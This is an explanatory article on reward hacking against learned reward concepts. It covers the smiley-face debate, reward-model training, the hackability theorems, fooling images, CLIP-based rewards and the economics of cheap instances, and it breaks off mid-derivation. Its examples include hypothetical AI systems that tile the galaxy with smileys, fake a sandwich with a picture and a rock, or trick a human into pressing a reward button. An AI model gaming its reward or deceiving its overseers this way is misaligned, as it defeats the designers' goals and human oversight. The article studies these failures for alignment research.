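# Reward hacking through easily produced instances of a learned concept

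## Learned concepts as targets for an optimiser

Reward hacking occurs when a system raises the score it is pursuing while the result its designers wanted gets worse or never arrives. Sometimes the score is a written rule, such as the points in a video game. Often it is a learned concept, a function trained on labelled examples that scores how well an object fits a category ("a smile", "a helpful answer", "a successful grasp"). In practice, such functions also give high scores to some objects that the designers did not want, and a few of these, called easy instances, are very easy to make or find. An optimiser that pursues the score tends to settle on easy instances.

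### The smiley-face exchange

An early dispute about this began when Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) against governing intelligent machines by laws like Isaac Asimov's. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give the machines emotions instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned recognition into much more capable machines as the source of reward, positive for happiness and negative for unhappiness. The capable machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and those predictions would serve as rewards too.

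Hibbard warned that maximising average human happiness might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. But he attributed that danger to reducing values to a single number, and had no similar worry about the recogniser.

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the recogniser. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he asked whether a neural network trained on human smiles would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, and whether a superintelligence with that network as its goal would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, quotes the passage and calls its assumptions contradictory, since they require a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. The two also argued on a mailing list that June, where Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two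 draft papers*, said that anyone able to build a superintelligence will also be able to build a recogniser more accurate than present-day humans, which "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys.

Yudkowsky (2006), in the same thread, agreed that a superintelligence, or even an ordinary neural network, can tell a molecular smiley from a human smile. A machine can tell two images apart by comparing their pixels, but sorting them into wanted and unwanted takes information that neither image contains. Suppose the training data consist of three smiles marked positive and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked negative, and the machine later meets new smiles, galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smileys. A rule that accepts only the human smiles and a rule that also accepts the molecular smileys both fit every label in the training data. More intelligence helps a machine notice differences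 between objects, but it does not by itself determine which differences should count.

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), an essay that came out of this exchange, illustrates the point with a story about the US Army. He never found the story's source and says it may not be true. Researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then sorts 100 new photographs without a mistake, but it does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The 100 test photographs had the same flaw, so success on them was no evidence that the network would work on photographs from other sources. Such inputs are off-distribution, meaning that they are unlike the examples on which the learned concept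 was trained.

Molecular smileys are far outside the training distribution. Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out in an earlier message of the thread that a young AI cannot make them, so its programmers never get to label one "not a smile". Once the AI can make them, it is too late to correct it, because a vast number of smileys outweighs the programmers' frowns.

In his reply of 15 June, Hibbard (2006) gave a better answer than his first, arguing that people broadly agree about how to classify things and that a sufficiently intelligent learner will pick up that consensus if it is rewarded for agreeing with humans. Hardly anyone would classify a molecular smiley as a human. He also withdrew his hard-wired recogniser of 2001 in favour of the design in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), which has two sets of learning processes that run side by side. One learns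 to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the humans it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to behave, and is rewarded for the happiness that the first set recognises.

The two data sets do not refute this. They show that a wrong rule can fit the labels, but not that a given learning method will choose it. Yudkowsky himself says that the choice depends on the method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others when many fit the data. How closely the biases of real learning systems match human ones is an empirical question, and later critics of the smiley-face argument pressed him on it.

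*Magical Categories* has a second argument, which applies even if the recogniser is good. Suppose Hibbard's machine learns a concept that covers every human facial expression he would call a smile and no others. While the machine is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing people, so the design seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, Yudkowsky writes, it will wire a human face into a permanent smile and start making copies. The recogniser would be correct to count these as smiles, because they are human faces and they are smiling.

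He makes the same objection to the two-layer design of 2004. Even if it worked, he says, the machine would mass-produce things that lie close, in its own conceptual space, to programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because "hydrogen atoms are easy to make". This "conceptual space" corresponds to what is now usually called a representation space, where a model represents its inputs as internal vectors and inputs it treats alike lie close together. The copies need not look like programmers to a human, because they only have to land in the right region of that space.

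The essay contains two kinds of easily produced instance. A molecular smiley is a false positive, since it does not belong to the intended concept. The wired face is a marginal member, because it is arguably a smile but lacks the happiness that made smiles worth pursuing. Hibbard's appeal to recognition accuracy addresses false positives, but it does little to address marginal members, because an accurate recogniser of smiles ought to accept them.

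The exchange also runs together three things that are easier to think about separately: a learned score, an optimiser, and a difference in difficulty between ways of obtaining the score. A recogniser that errs on one object in a billion does little harm when it sorts holiday photographs, because nobody is searching for that object. An optimiser does search, but the search is harmless as long as pleasing people remains the easiest way to obtain smiles, which is why Yudkowsky's machine behaves well at first. As the machine becomes more capable, the score stays the same but the difficulty of each way of obtaining it changes, and the easiest way may now be one that nobody had pictured (writers on AI alignment use the name "edge instantiation" for solutions at such extremes). The remark about hydrogen concerns this change in difficulty, while Hibbard's replies are almost entirely about the quality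 of the score.

### From human judgements to a score

Neither man specified an algorithm for the recogniser. A common method today, especially for language models, is to train a reward model, which is a learned concept whose score serves as the reward for training or selecting outputs. The training data are comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, which is easier to do consistently than giving each answer a mark out of ten. The reward model is a neural network that takes in an answer $A$ (together with the question) and puts out a single number, $r(A)$. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the human choices:

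$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that the person picks $A$ is 50%. If $A$ scores one point higher, it is about 73%, and if $A$ scores three points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the network step by step to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predictions.

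The finished network scores any text, including texts unlike anything the raters read. Its scores for those unfamiliar texts are extrapolated from the raters' choices. The true objective, which is what the designers want, influences the network only through its effect on those choices. The learned score approximates the true objective, perhaps very well on ordinary answers, but the training procedure does not check the approximation on other texts.

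### Four ways to pursue a score

A score has no effect on outputs until something selects for high scores. The policy is the model that produces the outputs or actions, and the base policy is that model before it is optimised against the score. Optimisation pressure is how strongly outputs are selected for a high score. Researchers often express it as the KL divergence between the new policy and the base policy, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as the new policy puts more of its probability on outputs that the base policy rarely gave.

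The simplest optimiser is best-of-$n$ sampling. The base policy writes $n$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change, so it could have given any of these answers without the optimiser. However, rare answers are more likely to appear among the samples as $n$ grows. An easy instance that the base policy produces once in a thousand tries appears in fewer than 2% of batches of sixteen but in about 63% of batches of a thousand, and the system returns it whenever it has the top score.

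In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's outputs, and an update to the policy's parameters makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, an odd habit that scores slightly better becomes common, variations on it appear, and some of those score better still. The policy can end up producing outputs that no realistic number of samples from the base policy would have contained.

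Gradient ascent on the input doesn't need a policy. If the learned concept is a differentiable function, one can calculate how a small change in each pixel of an image would affect its score, change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeat. Without an added constraint, the result need not look like an image that a camera could take, and the search may quickly go off-distribution.

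A planner uses a model of the world to predict the outcomes of various sequences of actions, scores those outcomes and carries out the sequence with the best one. Hibbard's machines are planners. In his 2004 paper, he proposes weighting long-term happiness heavily so that they do not pursue immediate pleasure that leads to later unhappiness. He expects this weighting to lead them to use their simulation models to analyse what causes long-term happiness. Reinforcement learning drifts towards an easy instance by small steps, but a planner can go straight to one by choosing a course of action it has never tried, provided that its model predicts a high score. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on this ability.

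### Reward hacking, formally

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. This description covers much more than learned concepts. Their first example is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. Formally, they call a pair of reward functions hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

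Their cleaning robot example shows that a small change can make a proxy hackable. The owner of a house values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. If the robot gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable, because no plan that earns more proxy points leaves fewer rooms clean. If only the attic earns a point, the robot ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner ranks them the other way round. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be hackable. If the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, a proxy of one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it gives the attic and bedroom together a higher score than the kitchen alone, although their true value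 is only 2.5.

The robot chooses among only eight plans, whereas the main theorem covers all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities. According to the paper's abstract, two reward functions can be unhackable on that set only if one of them is constant. The theorem itself also allows pairs that rank all policies in the same order, but optimising the proxy then loses nothing.

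The reason is that the expected proxy reward and the expected true reward are both linear functions of how often a policy takes each action in each situation (its visit counts, with later visits discounted). Each is the sum of these counts multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. When a policy can shift its probabilities freely, it can change the counts slightly in every direction that the environment permits. If the two functions point in different directions, some such change raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are close to the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not prevent this, because both sets still leave room for such changes. With a finite set of policies, however, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

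Skalse and colleagues infer that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and cannot be safely optimised. Hackability roughly follows from their theorem, but the claim about safety is much stronger than what they prove, and most of the reasons for caution come from their own paper. Two reward functions count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the loss and however unlikely an optimiser is to find that pair. The definition is also symmetric, so it includes complicated behaviour that the proxy scores too low, and they observe that a robot learning to wash dishes will not stumble on a solution to climate change. Their proofs cover finite environments with rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They also note that practitioners had so far usually avoided reward hacking, with some care.

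The theorem does not account for how easily a failure can be produced. It guarantees a direction in which the proxy improves and the true reward declines, but it does not show whether best-of-$n$ sampling or a planner would go that way. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work weight each failure by the probability that an optimiser encounters it. That probability depends heavily on how easy the failure is to produce.

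## Why a learned concept gives high scores to the wrong things

Since a learned concept scores every possible input but people label only some of them, the learning method has to fill in the rest.

### What the labels leave open

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky gives a fuller version of the smiley-face data, with eleven labelled objects followed by eleven new ones that the machine encounters only after becoming superintelligent. Two rules classify them as follows:

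| Objects | Label | Rule 1: human smiles only | Rule 2: molecular smileys too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles 1, 2, 3 | smile | smile | smile |
| Frowns 1, 2, 3, 5; cats 1, 2; boat 1; car 1 | not a smile | not a smile | not a smile |
| Smile 4 | none | smile | smile |
| Molecular smileys 1, 2 | none | not a smile | smile |
| Frowns 6, 7; cats 3, 4; galaxies 1, 2; nanofactories 1, 2 | none | not a smile | not a smile |

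There are $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ ways to sort the eleven new objects into smiles and non-smiles, and all of them are consistent with the labels. The number is far larger for real images. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ such images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to divide them into two classes. Each label rules out half of the remaining divisions, so a learner that favors none of these divisions would need a label for every image.

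Learning methods need far fewer labels because of their inductive bias, which often favours simple rules. *Conservative concept*, an entry on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, gives an example. Someone has a category in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it also accepts −1 and $9^{999}$, which resemble the examples only in being odd. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and accepts far fewer numbers, but is slightly more complicated.

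A simple rule can be wrong even about ordinary objects, as in the story of the tanks and the weather. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) report a similar but better-sourced story, which the machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich told them about his own laboratory. A classifier there learned to distinguish types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The laboratory had made the slides for different bugs on different days, and the classifier was distinguishing them by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

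### Which statistical guarantees fail

Statistical learning theory states conditions under which a learner will make few errors. The best-known guarantee concerns a learner that picks its rule from a fixed collection of $|H|$ rules after seeing $n$ examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate of every rule on the training examples is within

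$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its error rate on the whole distribution. For a million rules, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the gap is at most about three percentage points. (For the collection of all possible rules on images, the bound is so large that it says nothing, which is the same need for a preference in another form.)

The guarantee holds only for new examples from the same distribution. If that distribution consists of photographs and contains no molecular smileys, the two rules in the table have the same error rate on it, and collecting ten times as many photographs would not distinguish them.

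A second approach, online learning, drops this assumption. The learner classifies one object at a time and then sees the correct answer, and even an adversary may choose the objects. For some collections of rules, the learner makes at most $k\sqrt{T}$ more errors over $T$ objects than the best single rule, where $k$ depends on the collection. If $k = 1$, that is at most 100 extra errors in 10,000 decisions. This limits the number of errors but not when they happen, so one may fall on a decision that nobody can reverse. The approach also assumes that someone supplies the correct answer each time.

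In active learning, the learner looks for objects on which its remaining candidate rules disagree and asks a person about them. If every answer eliminates half of the candidates, twenty questions are enough to narrow a million rules to one. Active learning is the most promising of the three for molecular smileys, because a programmer can answer a question about a smiley that does not exist yet. However, a rich collection of rules may contain many that agree with the correct one on every object but one, with a different exception for each rule. Each question then eliminates at most one of these rules, so the learner has to ask about objects one by one.

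An optimiser makes the distribution shift worse because it selects inputs for their high scores. Taylor and colleagues point out that the negative examples that matter then are edge cases, which are often rare in the training set.

### A score as a direction

How high scores come to extend beyond the examples is easiest to see when the score is a direction or a similarity in representation space. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two neural networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on images with captions, so that an image and its own caption get vectors pointing in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity directly as a reward:

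$$R = \frac{\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{s}}{\|\mathbf{g}\| \, \|\mathbf{s}\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the text network's vector for a description of the task, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and $\mathbf{s}$ is the image network's vector for a picture of the simulated world's current state. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The concept comes entirely from CLIP's earlier training on captions, so nobody labels any robot poses.

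Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP to reward a simulated humanoid for eight poses. A human rater counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. For five of the poses, including kneeling and the splits, all 100 attempts succeeded. The success rate was 64% for hands on hips and zero for crossed arms and for standing on one leg. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round. The researchers suspect that CLIP cannot tell hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing. If they are right, a robot that merely stands gets about the same reward as one that crosses its arms, and standing is easier to learn.

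The pictures also had to look like CLIP's training data. With the simulator's original colours and camera, kneeling succeeded in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and adding a better camera angle raised it to 100%. Kneeling also needed the largest of the four CLIP models tested, since training with the other three failed every time. These results are encouraging for learned rewards, but the researchers left the effect of stronger optimisation pressure on the reward for future work.

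A made-up smile detector with two features shows what can happen under such pressure. Let $c$ be how sharply the mouth curves upwards (negative for a frown), and $w$ how much the skin wrinkles around the eyes. In the training pictures, $c$ lies between −1 and 1, and $w$ between 0 and 1. Suppose training produces the score $f = 4c + w$, which the formula $1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns into a confidence that the picture shows a smile. The last column gives the score a CLIP-style reward would assign to each picture, which is the cosine between the picture's features and the direction $(4, 1)$.

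| Picture | $c$ | $w$ | $f$ | Confidence | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical frown | −0.6 | 0.2 | −2.2 | 10% | −0.84 |
| Typical smile | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 98.4% | 0.83 |
| Broadest smile in the training data | 1 | 1 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.86 |
| Drawn arc without eyes | 3 | 0 | 12 | 99.9994% | 0.97 |
| Arc curved ten times as sharply | 30 | 0 | 120 | almost 100% | 0.97 |

No training picture has a mouth curve above 1, so the labels don't determine whether the score should keep rising, level off or fall beyond that point. A linear function with these coefficients can only keep rising. Using the cosine removes the advantage of exaggeration, since the sharper arc scores no higher than the other one. But both arcs still score higher than every real smile in the table, because the direction $(4, 1)$ gives so little weight to the eyes.

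A common type of neural network is nonlinear overall but linear far from the origin. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, study networks whose units pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every output is a linear function plus a constant. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the point $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the output for class $k$ is $\alpha(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. The top class's lead over the others grows linearly with $\alpha$, and the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%. This happens for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have the same coefficients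 in that region.

By the same reasoning, if a network of this type outputs a single score, then far enough along any such line the score will rise forever, fall forever or stay constant.

The theorem has limits as an account of reward hacking. Hein and colleagues say that it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum and so cannot be scaled up indefinitely. It also does not cover the usual reward models for text, which have a different architecture. Some other types of function do not become highly confident far from the data. For example, radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance from the input to the training examples, give every class nearly the same confidence there. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class can also prevent arbitrarily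 high confidence in other networks.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, found the same overconfidence in image classifiers, even though pixel values are bounded. They tested AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and LeNet, a smaller network trained on handwritten digits. They evolved pictures to get high scores, using a program that changed pictures at random and kept, for each category, the one with the highest confidence so far.

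When the program changed pixels independently, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that LeNet classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence over all categories was about 22%, although 45 categories had a picture that it classified with at least 99% confidence. The researchers switched to an encoding that favours regular patterns such as symmetry and repetition, and the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, about as high as for natural photographs. Most of these pictures were unrecognisable to people. Gradient ascent on the pixels also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that received 99.99% confidence.

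Nguyen and colleagues attribute these high scores to the amount of space a classifier assigns to each category. A network trained only to tell categories apart learns boundaries between them, and in a space with many dimensions, the region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the area the training examples occupy. A point deep inside such a region may get higher confidence than a real photograph near the boundary.

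However, the pictures do contain some features of the categories the network assigned to them. The "starfish" picture has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" picture has red stitching on white. Many pictures repeat one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. These features distinguish one category from the other 999, which is all that the training required. Some of the pictures also worked on a second network with different random starting weights. When two copies of AlexNet were compared, both gave the same top category for about 64% of the pictures, but both had at least 99% confidence for only about 6%. So part of the effect comes from features that any network learns from such data, and part is specific to one network.

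Labelling the fooling images as a separate category and retraining did not protect the digit network. Evolution found new fooling images in each of fifteen rounds. For AlexNet, a single round cut the median confidence in the fooling images from 88% to 12%. The researchers suspect that AlexNet learned to recognise the style of the generated images, which is easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

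These figures are out of date. AlexNet misclassified about 43% of ordinary test photographs, and gradient ascent on some later classifiers, trained to resist small disturbances to their inputs, produces pictures that people can recognise. The explanation still holds, because it requires only a boundary and a large space with few examples in it.

### Different behaviours with the same score

In the fooling-image experiment, the wrong things score higher than most of the right ones. An optimiser can also go astray when they merely score the same. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, build a general account on this that they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Suppose that the true value of an answer depends on a rich set of features $z$, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. Training cannot measure all of these,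 so it produces an evaluator

$$e(x,y) = C(z; x, y),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, and $C$ an operator that compresses the features into a score. The compression gives many different answers the same score. A flawed evaluator may score a valid proof and a fabricated argument alike, for instance, if it checks only the final result.

Rocamonde and colleagues' paper contains a case where one can see the compression in the formula. To reduce the influence of irrelevant details, they add a neutral description ("a humanoid robot") and draw a line in representation space from its vector $\mathbf{b}$ to the task's vector $\mathbf{g}$. They then move the image vector $\mathbf{s}$ part of the way towards its nearest point on that line, $\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}$, before comparing it with $\mathbf{g}$:

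$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| \alpha\, \text{proj}_L\, \mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \right\|^2$$

Here all three vectors have length 1. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula reduces to the cosine reward. At $\alpha = 1$ only position along the line counts, so two pictures that differ only at right angles to it get the same score. This helps if the pictures differ in a shadow on the floor, but it is a mistake if they differ in whether the robot has fallen over. Rocamonde and colleagues could not be sure that the line captured everything relevant, so they tuned $\alpha$, and most intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

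The hypothesis includes two further causes. Optimisation pushes policies into the evaluator's blind spots, and evaluators and policies that adapt to each other over repeated training often preserve those blind spots. Wang and colleagues use the three causes together to explain failures ranging from long-winded answers to tampering with tests.

Compression alone is too broad an explanation. In the hypothesis's own notation, the true objective is also a single number calculated from $z$, so it too gives many different answers the same score, which is correct if they are equally good. The harm comes from giving the same score to answers that the true objective would score differently. The hypothesis in this form doesn't quantify how much an evaluator compresses, so it doesn't predict which of two evaluators will fail first. It also explains less about the drawn arc or the fooling images, where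 the problem is a score that rises too far. It is best read as a hypothesis that organises known failures.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of test pairs in which it prefers the same answer as a human rater. Accuracy is an average over the test set, but optimisation changes which answers the policy gives. Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of answer by ten points and makes no other error. If the base policy writes such an answer once in 100,000 tries, the average error is 0.0001 points, and most test sets would contain no example of it. If optimisation makes the policy write only such answers, the average error rises to ten points, although the reward model has not changed.

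Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different share of the human preferences in the training data for each. Each reward model served once as the true objective, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the true objective, then compared the two policies' gains in true score.

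Accuracy partly predicted the outcome, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when the optimiser was best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 when it was reinforcement learning. But proxies of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. For reinforcement learning, accuracy was more informative when the better answer in each test pair came from near the top of the true ranking, and for best-of-$n$ sampling when it came from the middle. The researchers attribute this to how far each method pushes the policy, which fits the arithmetic above, since errors matter most on the answers the optimised policy produces. The experiment probably understates the problem of easy instances, because the ten models differed only in randomly reversed labels and shared a starting point, so an answer that all of them overrated would not have counted as an error.

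Other studies give mixed evidence on whether more accurate reward models produce better language models. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), language models did best when trained with moderately accurate reward models, although learned models were also used to judge quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several findings that more accurate reward models do not necessarily yield stronger language models. By contrast, *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its new benchmark strongly predict how well a reward model works in best-of-$n$ sampling. For reinforcement learning, it found that results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model descend from the same model.

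A weak result after training is not always caused by reward hacking. If a reward model ranks answers correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from and can end up mediocre without finding any easy instance. The gap between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's results is therefore good evidence that average error is a poor safety test, but much weaker evidence about how common easy instances are.

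### A sandwich and a picture of one

In many systems, the learned concept scores camera images or other sensor readings, but the designers want something in the world that causes such readings. The concept can therefore be correct about every reading and still reward a fake that produces the same readings.

Taylor and colleagues describe a system whose task is to put food in a room. A camera and a scale record various objects, people label the readings, and a person in the room presses a button when there is food. The system might then place a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, put a rock of the right weight on the scale, and trick the person into pressing the button. The training data fit "there is a sandwich in the room" and "the readings look as if there were one" equally well. Adding sensors makes the deception harder, but the data still fit both interpretations.

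Their suggestion is to define the goal in the system's model of the world. Let $G$ be a state in which there is certainly a sandwich, because a person has just put it there, and let $\phi$ turn any state $S$ into a short vector. The system then pursues

$$U(S) = -\|\phi(S) - \phi(G)\|^2,$$

which is highest when $S$ is close to $G$ in representation space. Everything depends on $\phi$. If it keeps only what the camera shows at present, the picture and the sandwich get the same vector. But the two states lead to different observations later, since moving the camera would reveal that the picture is flat. A $\phi$ trained to predict future observations therefore has a reason to separate them.

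That fails if the system connects its sensors to a virtual reality in which every future observation is of a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues note that putting a real sandwich in the room is probably easier than building such a simulation, so the danger is greater for tasks that are very hard to do honestly. They propose requiring $\phi$ to change slowly. Just before the simulation takes over, the system can still look and find no sandwich, so $\phi$ assigns that moment a vector far from $\phi(G)$. If $\phi$ changes slowly, it cannot jump from that vector to $\phi(G)$ in one step. The proposal is informal, and they say it needs theoretical and experimental work.

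A learner can still get a concept wrong when the concept classifies the causes of its observations rather than the observations themselves. In the *conservative concept* entry's example, a poisonous burrito can look identical to a safe one in a photograph, so the concept should classify burritos rather than pictures of them. But if none of the training burritos contained poison, the labels give the learner no reason to exclude it. Adding a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example may not stop the learner from accepting one with ricin or a radioactive isotope of iodine.

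The same confusion can arise for a concept inside a model. Suppose developers find the pattern of internal activity that occurs when an AI system represents human flourishing, and make that pattern the goal. The pattern might also occur when the system represents somebody saying the words "human flourishing", perhaps in a video, and such a video is much easier to produce than flourishing people.

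### What a perfect recogniser removes

Let $L$ be the set of objects that get high scores, $K$ the intended concept, and $W$ the set of objects the designers want. Every easy instance is in $L$ but not in $W$. It is a false positive if it falls outside $K$, like the printed sandwich, and a marginal member if it falls inside $K$, like the poisonous burrito, which is arguably still a burrito. A perfect recogniser has $L = K$ and therefore no false positives, but it still gives a high score to every object in $K$ that is not in $W$.

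Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make some. It may make extremely tiny ones, because these are still screwdrivers and are cheaper to make. More generally, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom the paper quotes, says that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Size is one of these unconstrained variables if the system's concept of a screwdriver doesn't specify it.

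One could reasonably reply that the designers taught the wrong concept. If they had used the label "a screwdriver I would be glad to have", the tiny screwdrivers would be false positives, which a better recogniser would reject. So whether an easy instance is a false positive or a marginal member depends on which concept the designers set out to teach. In principle, they can turn every marginal member into a false positive by teaching the concept "what we want".

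But that concept is harder to learn from examples, because its boundary depends on purposes that the examples may never involve. Yudkowsky remarks that someone sorting artworks would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Someone who rejects a tiny sculpture of a smiling face as a goal for a superintelligence is therefore relying on what the machine is for, as well as on what a smile is. His more serious example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. A machine could learn from any number of ancient Greek examples to tell living people from dead ones without error, and still have no basis for a judgement about her. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that divided her family did not influence any of the labels. To get such a case right, the machine would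 have to detect that the case is new and ask for guidance.

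## Why cheap instances win

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, say that optimisation finds an evaluator's blind spots because high scores are computationally cheaper there. "Cheaper" can mean that an object uses less of a limited budget, or that a search finds it more often. These advantages are separate and disappear under different conditions.

### A fixed budget

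Suppose an optimiser has 1,000 units of money, energy or material, and its total score is the sum of the scores of everything it makes. A genuine instance (one the designers would want) takes 100 units to make and scores 1. An easy instance takes 1 unit and scores 0.8. The optimiser can make ten genuine instances, for a total of 10, or a thousand easy ones, for a total of 800.

In general, if each object of a given kind has score $s$ and uses $c$ units of a budget $B$, putting the whole budget into that kind earns $Bs/c$. The total is highest when the whole budget goes to the kind with the highest $s/c$, which is 0.8 for the easy instances here and 0.01 for the genuine ones. The recogniser in this example ranks the two kinds correctly, so it would pass a test of its accuracy on pairs.

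The genuine instances would win only if the recogniser scored the easy ones below 0.01. The larger the difference in the resources needed, the lower that score would have to be. If an easy instance took a billionth of the resources of a genuine one, it would have to score below a billionth. The logistic formula that turns a network's output into a confidence never gives exactly zero, and even an output of −20 gives about two billionths, which is still too high. A cut-off that sets low scores to zero would fix this, but the optimiser would then produce whichever object just above the cut-off is easiest to make. Banning one easy instance has a similar result if another takes 2 units to make and also scores 0.8, because using the budget on that one would still give a total score of 400.

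The same calculation applies to Yudkowsky's galaxy of molecular smileys, with far more resources. The easy instance can also win when the system can produce only one object, because reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards. A reward that arrives after $t$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Suppose the genuine object earns a reward of 1 after 100 steps and the easy one earns 0.8 after one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the genuine object is worth 0.37 and the easy one 0.79. The genuine object is worth more only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.998.

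### Rarity under a KL penalty

A language model usually returns one answer at a time and doesn't divide its resources among copies. An answer is then easy to produce mostly when the base policy already gives it fairly often. Difficult solutions tend to be rare because every step has to be right. A policy that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a forty-step solution in about 1.5% of attempts and a three-step trick in about 73%.

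Developers often train such a policy to earn a high score while paying a penalty for moving away from the base policy. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the base probability of an answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ its new probability and $r(y)$ its score, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation pressure. The solution takes only a few lines, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in an appendix. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so one adds the term $\lambda\left(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\right)$, differentiates with respect to each $\pi(y)$ and sets the result to zero:

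$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

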